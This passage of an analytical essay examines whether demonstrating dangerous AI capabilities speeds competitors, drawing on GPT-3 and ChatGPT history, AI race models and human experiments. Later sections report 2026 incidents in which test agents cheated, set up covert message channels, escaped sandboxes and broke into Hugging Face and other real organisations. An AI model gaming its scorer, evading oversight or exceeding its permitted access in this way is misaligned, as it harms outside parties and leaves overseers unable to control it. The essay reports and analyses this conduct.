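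The best direct testimony comes from Geoffrey Irving, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019. He told Cottier that the people behind Gopher had started to scale up language models soon after he arrived, months before GPT-3 was public, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". OpenAI's success therefore sped up work that DeepMind had already begun. Cottier could not determine whether the push came from inside knowledge, the GPT-3 paper or the excitement that followed it. The paper also described how OpenAI had built the model, so the six-month estimate covers the idea and the method together. A warning that showed only the result would presumably save rivals less time.

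OpenAI and DeepMind both delayed publishing their papers. Rethink Priorities puts the delay at about four months for GPT-3 and nine for Gopher, and Cottier thinks, without a precise estimate, that this slowed imitators significantly. DeepMind's delay also made it look further behind OpenAI than it was. It had trained Gopher by December 2020 but published nothing about it for another year, so it appeared to be 19 months behind. Cottier's rough guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 seven months before publishing it, which would put the two models about 14 months apart. Comparing announcement dates can therefore give a misleading estimate of how quickly rivals catch up.

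### ChatGPT and the models that already existed

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview on 30 November 2022. Its underlying model, GPT-3.5, was already available to OpenAI's business customers, so competitors learned little from the release about what was technically possible. The new part was that anyone could talk to the model. ChatGPT is therefore close to a pure case of an attention hazard.

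Google responded to ChatGPT by imitating it with a chatbot called Bard. Kube-Dojo's *The Product Shock*, a chapter of an online AI course, dates Bard to 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT. It gives 7 February for Microsoft's new version of its Bing search engine, which used a newer OpenAI model. Google opened Bard only to selected testers at first. It based the chatbot on LaMDA, its own earlier family of language models, which Cottier counted as comparable to GPT-3.

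The same was true of other companies that spring. In one week in March 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Spring?* (2023), OpenAI released GPT-4, Google opened its PaLM language model to developers, Anthropic launched Claude, and Tsinghua University in China launched a Chinese-English chatbot resembling ChatGPT. The Chinese search company Baidu announced Ernie Bot, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the first serious Chinese competitor to ChatGPT. Most of these developers already had a suitable model before ChatGPT appeared. Google had announced PaLM, Tsinghua had published a model that Cottier thought was probably better than GPT-3, and Baidu had its own large model. Anthropic had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022.

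So ChatGPT can't have caused those models to exist. It may well have caused companies to release them sooner, since an unreleased model looks like a missed opportunity once a competitor has millions of users. Competitors' progress also removed one of Anthropic's reasons for holding Claude back. Each developer that demonstrates a model makes it easier for the next one to argue that withholding its own no longer protects anybody.

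The effect on investors is harder to judge. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (2023), Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues wrote that ChatGPT appeared to have increased both the pace of AI progress and the hype about it. They also reported that over the previous year Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI, and Google $300 million in Anthropic. But they cited those sums as evidence of general interest in advanced AI and did not attribute them to ChatGPT. Two of the start-ups they mention, Adept and Generally Intelligent, date from 2022, which suggests that some of the enthusiasm came before ChatGPT.

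If publicity does bring in money, its effect goes beyond the idea hazard, because it can also help developers who already knew that the technology worked but couldn't afford it. Cottier found that a shortage of computing power was the main thing keeping most developers from building their own GPT-3, and a well-funded start-up can buy computing power.

Publicity also did some of what defenders of demonstrations hope for. Wasil and colleagues credit Microsoft's Bing chatbot with making people more aware of the risks of AI. Within about ten weeks, one wave of products had apparently both intensified the competition and alarmed the public.

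### What OpenAI's forecasters expected

OpenAI considered this problem before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. In section 2.12 of its system card, the company said it was particularly concerned that racing between developers would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring advanced AI sooner. It called these dangers *acceleration risk*. The term covers competitors lowering their safety standards to keep up, as well as imitation.

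OpenAI recruited expert forecasters, chosen for their record in forecasting competitions, to find out how the launch of GPT-4 might add to the risk. It asked them how concrete indicators of acceleration would respond to changes in the launch, such as its timing, the way OpenAI communicated about the model, and how it made money from it. The forecasters predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration, including delaying the launch by a further six months and publicising GPT-4 more quietly than OpenAI had publicised GPT-3.

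OpenAI then qualified the advice about publicity, saying it had learned from recent launches that quiet communication can have limited effect, particularly when a model offers new abilities that are easy to use. It didn't name the launches, but ChatGPT was very likely one of them. GPT-3 had already attracted attention despite the dull paper about it. In both cases the attention came from users, who showed one another what they had made. A developer that keeps its own announcements quiet still can't control what people say about a model once they have access to it.

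OpenAI also studied how GPT-4 might affect international stability. It concluded that the most likely effect was greater demand for competing products in other countries. It listed conditions that could speed up AI development, including government innovation policies, informal alliances between states, formal export-control agreements, and scientists sharing unwritten know-how. A developer can influence the last of these through its hiring and secrecy rules, but has little control over the others.

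OpenAI gave acceleration risk as one reason it had spent months on safety work before the launch. It put the figure at eight months in the version of the card attached to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), and at six in the stand-alone edition, with a footnote explaining that some of the work, such as safety tests of earlier versions of the model, had begun before that. Both editions date the preparations for launch from early August 2022, a little over seven months before the release. The two figures probably differ because of what OpenAI counted as safety work, and the difference doesn't affect the forecast, which concerned a *further* six months.

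The forecast is limited evidence. OpenAI did not publish a figure for how much either change would help or name the indicators that the forecasters had to predict, and it called its approach experimental. Nobody can check the prediction about delay, because OpenAI released GPT-4 in March. It did not explain why it decided against waiting longer. Still, the exercise shows that by early 2023 a leading developer regarded faster competition as a foreseeable risk of launching a model and had advice on how to reduce it.

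The advice suits a commercial launch better than a warning, because a company can sell a product quietly but can hardly warn the public quietly. Delay is easier to reconcile with a warning, since a developer can first brief those who need to act and tell everyone else later. In April 2026, Anthropic followed roughly half the advice. It kept Mythos Preview from the general public, so millions of users could not post their own examples, but it announced the model's abilities as prominently as it could.

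### Were Anthropic's rivals imitating Mythos Preview?

How soon a rival matches a new ability can't alone show whether the demonstration helped. When the match comes quickly, critics tend to see imitation, while defenders take it as proof that the rival was already working on the same thing. Suppose a developer demonstrates a capability in April. One rival matches it in June, and would have done so without the demonstration. Another matches it in September, but would otherwise have needed until December. The demonstration saved the slower rival three months and didn't speed up the faster one at all.

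A very short gap does at least rule out an imitator that started from scratch after the announcement, because copying a model takes time even when the method is public. Cottier estimates that Meta's team took 78 days to produce its copy of GPT-3, including 33 days of training, and it published four months after that. A rival that matched Mythos Preview within a few weeks of its announcement must have started work on its own model beforehand. If the rival took a year, the timing alone would not rule out an imitator that started from scratch.

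Events in 2026 suggest close competition. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face only months after Anthropic's announcement. The break-in is an imperfect comparison with Mythos Preview's success in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks, because it involved many agents and wasn't designed to test the same skills. But it is hard to see how OpenAI could have developed such an ability so soon if it had only learned from the announcement that it was possible.

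This argument leaves out that a developer can respond with a model it already has. For Bard, Google did not need to train a new model in 68 days, because it had one and only had to decide to turn it into a product. A developer that already had a strong general model in April 2026 could have responded to Mythos Preview by training it further on hacking, moving engineers to the task or bringing forward a security product. Any of these could take less time than training a model from scratch. So while the announcement probably did not cause Anthropic's nearest rivals to start building models of this class, it may have changed what they used them for. Confirming this would require their internal records, such as when they set up training on hacking tasks and what reason their managers gave.

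In June, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale. Competitors could then pay to use it and see what such a model did well, which they could learn more from than an announcement.

Writing about military technology, Bostrom suggests that secrets may leak faster the further a leader is ahead of its rivals, which would help them imitate it sooner. A country that rushes to invent the next generation of weapons might then gain no lasting advantage and only push both sides towards more destructive weapons. He concludes that a leader who wants to stay ahead for as long as possible may do best to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead.

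Mythos Preview presents a difficulty for Anthropic's defenders whether or not it was far ahead of other models. If it was, its announcement was valuable to competitors. If competitors were close behind, they learned little from the announcement, but the people repairing software had less time before others had the same ability.

That time runs out completely when somebody publishes the weights of a comparable model, because anyone with suitable hardware can then run it and remove its safeguards. GPT-3 had a long lead. Researchers could apply for the weights of an equally good model only after 23 months. Two and a half years after GPT-3's publication, in November 2022, Rethink Priorities was 90% confident that nobody had yet released a model clearly better than GPT-3 for immediate download. But the cost of copying GPT-3 had fallen about sevenfold in two years, and Cottier expected models at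 its level to spread faster in future as chips and methods improved. Open-source maintainers have a long backlog of flaws to fix, and they can't count on a lead as long as GPT-3's.

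## When showing a capability makes rivals take more risk

A competitor that already knows how to build a dangerous system learns little about the technology from someone else's demonstration. But it may learn that it is behind, or that a rival is closer than it thought. To gain time, it could shorten its safety tests, release a model before fixing the faults they found, or move researchers and computing power from safety to capability. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that much safety research consists of evaluating risks. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) An evaluation protects people only if the developer holds back when the result is bad, which a developer in a race may not do.

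OpenAI considered this danger in 2023 when it included falling safety standards in acceleration risk. Researchers can't observe whether rivals would have taken more care without a demonstration, so they have mostly studied the problem with mathematical models and, more recently, experiments.

### Why a small lead is dangerous

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

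A team that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster leaves everybody with 0. If a rival wins safely, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e, or *enmity*, is what a team loses when somebody else succeeds. At e = 0 the teams don't care who builds the AI, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, they know each other's capabilities, and one leads by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − D. The follower would then win, and its AI would work with a probability of almost s − D. If it holds back, the leader wins and the follower's expected payoff is s(1 − e). So the follower gains by undercutting the leader when

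s − D > s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader can't be safer than D/e without inviting the follower to overtake it. It has no reason to be less safe either, because at D/e it is already winning. Its safety therefore settles at D/e, or at 1 if the lead is as large as e or larger.

If e = 0.5, a lead of 0.3 gives the leader a safety level of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, which means a 40% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance. Once the lead reaches 0.5, the leader can be completely safe and still win. Only the gap matters, so two very capable teams that are 0.1 apart run the same risk as two mediocre teams that are 0.1 apart. The follower always loses, but the leader has to give up some safety because the follower might skip precautions to get ahead.

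### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and his co-authors worked out the danger under three conditions. With *public information*, every team knows every team's capability, as in the example above. With *private information*, each team knows only its own. With *no information*, no team knows any team's capability, even its own. They thought this last condition was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

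They conclude that the more teams know about capabilities, including their own, the greater the danger. Their detailed results are less uniform. For two teams and e = 0.5, their formulas give these average chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Capabilities from 0 to 1 | Capabilities from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Their own only | 56% | 19% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% |

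In both columns, the danger is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Making every team's capability public is safer than letting each team know only its own when capabilities vary little, but more dangerous when they vary more. Armstrong and colleagues explain that a team that knows only its own capability takes big risks only if that capability is low, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, one close rival is enough to make the winner reckless. As the range of capabilities widens, the chance that all the teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that two are close.

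A developer can't rely on averages to decide whether to disclose, because the effect depends on how far ahead the leader is. Suppose the leader's capability is 0.9. With two teams and private information, the leader's safety is c/(1 + e), or 0.9/1.5 = 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40%. If both capabilities become public and the follower's is 0.3, the lead is 0.6 and the leader can be completely safe. If the follower's is 0.8, the lead is only 0.1 and the chance of disaster doubles to 80%.

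### When luck can decide the race

In this model the team with the higher score always wins, even if it is ahead by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace that rule with a chance of winning that rises with a team's lead. Writing k for a team's capability minus its safety, team 1 wins with probability

exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂))

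where m is the *decisiveness* of the race. At m = 0 the winner is a matter of luck. As m grows without limit, the result approaches the original rule that the higher score always wins, and the leader's safety approaches D/e.

Decisiveness (m) determines how much a team improves its chance of winning by cutting corners. If one of two teams with equal scores lowers its safety by 0.1, the chance of disaster if that team wins rises by ten percentage points. When m = 1, its chance of winning rises only from 50% to 52%, too little for a sensible team to accept the added risk. The chance rises to 65% when m = 6 and to 99% when m = 50.

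Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when capabilities are public, rivals compete less if they discover they are far apart, but cut safety to get ahead if they discover they are close. Publicity is the most dangerous condition only when the race is highly decisive. In their simulation with an enmity of 0.9, publicity becomes more dangerous than private information when decisiveness (m) reaches about 6. That threshold is not extreme, since a team whose score is 0.5 higher then wins 95% of the time.

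Emery-Xu and his co-authors illustrate the two effects with the Cold War. When the Soviets launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, the Americans saw that a close rival was ahead. President Eisenhower gave new priority to a satellite programme he had allowed to drift, and the United States launched its first satellite four months later. The Soviets also boasted about their missiles, but did not prove their claims. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States hurried to build more missiles. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and his co-authors suggest that credible disclosure might have prevented that race.

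These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but they were chosen to fit the model. The missile case raises a problem for anyone warning about AI. By withholding the details of many flaws, Anthropic left competitors to guess how good Mythos Preview was. A competitor that overestimates the model may take more risks than the true gap would justify. Independent tests, such as those by the UK's AI Security Institute, can narrow the range of guesses without revealing usable attacks.

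### When the loser can cause the disaster too

*Racing to the Precipice* counts only the winner's safety. Emery-Xu and his co-authors also consider races in which the loser's tests or products can do damage, so that the safety of both sides determines the overall risk. If the winner's share of responsibility is 75%, for example, a winner with a safety level of 0.8 and a loser with 0.4 give an overall level of

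0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7

Sharing responsibility makes teams less careful overall. It gives weak teams a reason to take precautions, because their choices matter even if they lose. But each team bears the full loss of speed from its own precautions while part of the benefit goes to its rival, and this effect is stronger. In the no-information case with e = 0.5, splitting responsibility equally instead of leaving it all to the winner lowers each team's safety by a quarter, unless the teams already had more safety than they needed.

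Sharing responsibility in this sense is different from sharing safety research. In an online summary of the paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager recommend that when the losers of a race can cause a disaster, policymakers should focus on making the most capable developers safer, for example by having others share safety knowledge with the leader. A demonstration that publishes a way to test for or fix the danger it reveals would share some of that knowledge.

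### Building a system changes the race itself

Both models treat disclosure as if somebody had simply read out the capabilities that the teams already had. A developer that builds a stronger system in order to show it changes the capabilities as well. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and e = 0.5, and it trains a more powerful model to prove its point. The announcement then helps its rival to catch up, in one of the ways that GPT-3 helped DeepMind:

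| Stage | Lead | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new model | 0.3 | 40% |
| The leader trains the new model | 0.4 | 20% |
| The rival closes most of the gap | 0.1 | 80% |

The middle row supports the argument that a careful developer should stay well ahead, because a long lead gives it room to be careful. But the lead may not last after the announcement. A developer that starts behind can raise the risk even at the middle stage, before it has warned anybody. If building moves it from 0.3 behind the leader to 0.1 behind, the chance of disaster doubles from 40% to 80%. This result assumes that the developer catching up would cut corners to win. If it had credibly ruled that out, the leader wouldn't need to become less safe to defend itself.

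A demonstrator's claims about its system can also change the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that enmity may be high because two sides are old rivals or because the technology would give the winner a large advantage. When Amodei wrote that Mythos Preview proved AI's strategic importance, he gave governments a reason to care more about losing. At a lead of 0.3, increasing enmity (e) from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the leader's safety from 0.6 to 0.33 and raises the chance of disaster from 40% to 67%.

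A demonstration might also make the race more decisive by showing that a line of research works. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and some physicists still published important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take. They spent heavily to finish it and, according to Emery-Xu and his colleagues, gave safety less weight. Bostrom's idea hazard can therefore also affect people already building the technology, since they now know that extra effort will bring results.

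The size of the market also affects how much risk firms take. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a certain market size, firms race even though each expects to lose, on balance, from achieving AGI. A demonstration that shows commercial value as well as danger could help push a market past that size. In the model, splitting the same resources among more firms also shifts spending from safety towards speed, which counts against founding another company to set a careful example.

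### How well the race models fit the developers of 2026

Some of the assumptions fit AI development quite well. The leading developers are close in capability and watch each other's releases. Many of their new models improve on earlier ones by known methods, and Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races of that kind to be more decisive than races that require a new idea. For both reasons, a public demonstration in 2026 looks more dangerous than it would have been ten years earlier.

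Other assumptions fail:

- Nobody won the race when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic and OpenAI both went on releasing and selling new models.
- Developers don't choose their level of safety once and for all. They can lengthen their tests after an accident or put off training a model, as Anthropic did.
- A company doesn't need to be ahead to cause harm. OpenAI's agents would have broken into Hugging Face's systems whether or not OpenAI had the best model.
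- Competitors know each other's public models much better than their unreleased ones, so their situation lies somewhere between public and private information.
- Precautions do not always cost a company the race. Some of them also make a product easier to sell.

An even more important limitation for judging a warning is that the models assume every team already knows how much danger comes with each level of safety. Teams therefore learn nothing from a warning, so the models can show how a demonstration makes rivals hurry but not how it might frighten them into slowing down.

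Emery-Xu and his co-authors thought their version of the model explained why leading AI laboratories published their results and still invested in safety, contrary to what *Racing to the Precipice* would suggest. They argued that cutting corners isn't worth the risk when the path is even moderately uncertain. They also warned against relying too heavily on any single model, including their own.

### A race without a finishing line

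*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a newer model with no single winner. Instead of choosing once, two firms can change how fast they develop AI at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Each earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does, until a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Safety research and institutions improve at a steady rate, g, which is a fraction of full speed. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm's AI is beyond what safety research and institutions can handle.

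Whether the firms race depends on how likely a disaster is, how fast safety improves, and how strongly profits respond to progress. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If the effective risk of disaster is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain restraint. If it is above (1 − g)α, they can't keep racing forever, because a leader gains by pausing. Between these cut-offs, either racing or restraint can last. For example, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1.

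Greater danger therefore favours restraint, because neither firm can profit after a disaster. This gives defenders of demonstrations a mechanism that the older models lack. If a demonstration raises both firms' estimate of the risk from 0.3 to 0.8, restraint becomes possible. Fudenberg and Koh did not prove this, since they compared worlds with different known risks, not firms that change their minds. Both firms must also be convinced, and even a firm that believes in the danger may ignore the harm that falls on other people. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats that neglect as a separate obstacle to slowing down, alongside impatience and the contest between rivals.

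The same model gives a reason against building a stronger system to demonstrate the danger. Capabilities that already exceed what safety measures can handle keep creating risk even if both firms pause. If safety is too far behind, the firms lose so much by waiting for it to catch up that they prefer to keep racing. A developer trying to prove the danger could therefore advance so far that pausing is no longer worthwhile for the firms.

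In the middle range, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. If the rival slows down too, both do better. An announcement that combines alarm with talk of keeping a decisive lead may convince rivals of the danger but also lead them to expect a race.

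Openness helps in this model because it lets each firm check that the other is holding back, a mechanism that *Racing to the Precipice* doesn't include. If safety advances at half of full speed, a firm that can hide its progress for six months can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival reacts. Shortening that delay can therefore make restraint possible in the middle range of danger. Fudenberg and Koh suggest outside evaluators who follow a company's unreleased work, which suits the 2026 calls for developers to slow down together. An occasional dramatic announcement helps much less because it doesn't show what the company has been building since.

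### How people behave in a simulated race

These models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played a simple race online in pairs. In each round, each player chose safe or unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. After the fifth round, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round, and the player who had gone further won a large prize. A winner who had chosen unsafe development then risked losing everything. The risk was highest for winners who had chosen it in every round, at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on their group.

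The researchers found no significant difference in how safely people played at a 90% risk and at a 60% risk, although they had recorded a prediction beforehand that people would play more safely at 90%. People's general attitude to risk, measured before the game, didn't predict their choices either, but the opponent's last move did. When a player was level with the opponent and had just played safe, seeing the opponent play unsafe multiplied the odds of playing unsafe next by about 1.8.

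The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, the one behind was more likely to switch to unsafe, but this was statistically significant only if the analysis accounted for players' first moves. For players who had just played unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. The researchers looked for all of these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they say the patterns do not establish cause and effect.

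Still, the failed prediction casts some doubt on the idea that a stronger warning will slow people who are already racing. These players knew their risk exactly, and raising it by half made no measurable difference. Real developers might respond more, since they have months to think and a disaster could harm everyone, whereas a player's setback in the game hurt only that player. The experiment also can't settle the dispute about disclosure, because all the players could see each other's position. A better test would hide the positions from some pairs and reveal them to others, then compare pairs that were close with pairs that were far apart.

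AI models are not yet a sound substitute for people in such tests, though using them would be cheap. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had language models play the same game in groups of two to five. The models followed no common strategy, and adding players did not steadily increase unsafe play. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race.

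If developers behave like the human players, they will pay more attention to a demonstrator's actions than to its statements about the danger. Anthropic's rivals saw it withhold Mythos Preview and then sell a model of the same class two months later.

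## Harm done by the demonstrated system itself

Imitation and haste do their damage through other developers. But a working system can also cause harm directly, and anyone who wants to show a danger with a working system has to have one. The harm can come about in three ways:

- *Accident*: the system does damage while its developer is training or testing it.
- *Misuse*: once the developer releases the system, people use it to do harm on purpose.
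- *Theft or leakage*: people whom the developer never accepted as users get hold of it.

Keeping an AI system private prevents misuse by customers, but not accidents or theft. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. He thinks a clever model with bad aims will do damage before release, during training or internal tests.

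### Leaks and deliberate misuse

A handful of people from a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day in April 2026 that Anthropic announced its restricted release, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that one of them was a contractor for Anthropic and the group still had access when the story came out. They reportedly did not use the model for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating.

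Nobody reported that these people had copied the model's weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access. But if a small online group could gain access on the first day, a foreign intelligence service might too.

Deliberate misuse is much less well documented than accidents. OpenAI warned in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that others may use similar abilities for attacks as those abilities spread. That is a forecast, and it covers models that nobody built as a warning.

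### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent tries to break into software through a particular flaw. OpenAI uses the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. The company had switched off some of the protections that customers' versions have and relied on sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) to contain the agents.

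An internal research model did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and did not intend to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sold, played a smaller part.

The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some tasks were impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and they found ways to leave one another messages and to reach the internet. OpenAI invited METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working alone exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

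METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers by cheating, but believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the test's solutions, as Hugging Face had at first inferred. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

OpenAI's two accounts give this sequence of events:

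| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; around this time an OpenAI team notices |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff decide that the test can continue |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI takes the service the agents had compromised offline, repairs it and restarts the tests |
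| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its internal systems, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also took over one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The harm to customers was small. According to Hugging Face's later timeline, reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently connected with the tests.

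Hugging Face still had to replace credentials, rebuild machines, bring in forensic specialists and report the attack to law enforcement. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers and blocked the work, so staff switched to a model with published weights.

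METR's account is only partly independent. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential information from their report, though they said they had disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also admitted considering, while drafting, that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. Because the records were so large, they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

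### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real organisations. Claude breached three organisations in total, the first in April. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the test environment had left internet access open.

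The three models involved behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In four runs it extracted credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In each run it eventually recognised that the company was real, and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude took and used to go further into its systems. Claude had considered early on that this might be the real internet, in which case publishing the package would be wrong, but it talked itself out of the idea.
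- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

Anthropic finds it somewhat hopeful that the newest model was the one that stopped, but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. It describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That description is fair for most of what Mythos 5 did, since a model ordered to break into things during a test has little reason to hold back, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7.

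Anthropic managed to contact two of the victims before it published. Neither had noticed the break-in.

### What the incidents prove

Both companies ran these tests to find out how much damage their models could do, and the models harmed outsiders who had not agreed to take part. Schneier asks why the United States is not prosecuting OpenAI under the country's main anti-hacking law. He compares the attack to the Morris worm, a self-copying program that a graduate student released in 1988 and that spread out of control. He also suggests that the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. If a government mistook an accidental attack for a deliberate one, the harm could therefore extend far beyond the computers attacked.

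The attack on Hugging Face is better evidence of danger than most staged tests. Hugging Face detected it and published an account before anyone had traced the attack to OpenAI, so nobody can say that OpenAI wrote the story to suit itself. No one had told the agents to attack a real business, and several did so after noting in their written reasoning that it was probably outside their task.

The attack is stronger evidence of what such agents can do than of what they usually do. OpenAI later measured how often a model would compromise computer systems during ExploitGym, and found that adding the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. Some agents also refused to join in, and one described the activity on the message board as "clearly unethical".

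Neither company intended a demonstration, and OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" only afterwards. Although the incident is therefore a poor example of the strategy working as planned, it illustrates the risks well, because a developer that builds a system to demonstrate its dangers has to run very similar tests on a very similar kind of model, with the safeguards reduced.

The warning did have one quick effect. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic might not have looked through its records, and at least two companies would not have known that someone had broken into their systems.

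### Would the same systems have failed later?

A defender can argue that it was better for this failure to happen in July 2026 than later. The agents were trying to get test scores and took little that belonged to anyone's customers. A stronger model with the same faults, running inside a bank or a government department, could have done much more damage. OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including models that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon. This lends the argument some support, because those developers can now prepare.

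But the argument assumes that the failure would have happened anyway, and the model that did most of the damage had no later release in which it could have happened. OpenAI's training also helped to produce the fault. The company found that attempts to get round the test environment's limits became more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that the training then reinforced them. Some of that training took place while agents had their unauthorised message board and internet access. A model trained under closer supervision might not have developed the same habits.

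The versions customers used also had protections that the test left out. Even if those made the same failure a hundred times less likely in each use, that would be only partly reassuring, because customers use a model far more often than its developer tests it.

OpenAI's own timeline is the biggest problem for the defence. Agents had reached the internet by 26 May. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an internal service as a message board, but they let the run continue. OpenAI concedes that it should have acted sooner on some of these signs. If it had also applied its existing system for monitoring models' written reasoning to these tests, the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. So OpenAI could have learned most of the lesson from accidents on its own computers.

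Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose the July attack did 1 unit of harm, a later failure would do 50 units and had a 10% chance of happening, and learning the lesson halves that chance. The lesson then prevents an expected 5% × 50 = 2.5 units of harm, so the attack seems to have prevented more harm than it did. But if OpenAI could have learned four-fifths of the lesson from the signs in May and June, the attack itself contributed only the last fifth, which prevents 0.5 units, half the harm the attack did.

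Defenders' best argument is that companies ignore small accidents. OpenAI required monitoring for all tests of this kind, rebuilt its sandboxes and paused some training only after its agents had broken into another company. Perhaps nothing milder would have persuaded it. If so, that was because of how OpenAI handled its alerts, and a better-run company could have learned the same thing without another company being harmed.

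### The bird flu experiments

Virologists had a similar dispute more than a decade earlier. The H5N1 bird flu virus killed over 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. Two laboratories, one led by Ron Fouchier, wanted to know which genetic changes would let it spread between mammals, so that health officials could watch for those changes in nature. To find out, they created viruses that spread between ferrets.

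An American advisory board asked the researchers to hold back their results in case somebody used them to make a weapon. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in such work in early 2012, and the pause lasted more than eight months.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the chance that one laboratory doing this work for one year would start a pandemic. They took from American records a 0.2% chance per laboratory-year that a worker would become infected. Models of how influenza spreads gave a 5% to 60% chance that such an infection would go on to spread around the world. Multiplying the two gives the range:

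0.2% × 5% = 0.01%

0.2% × 60% ≈ 0.1%

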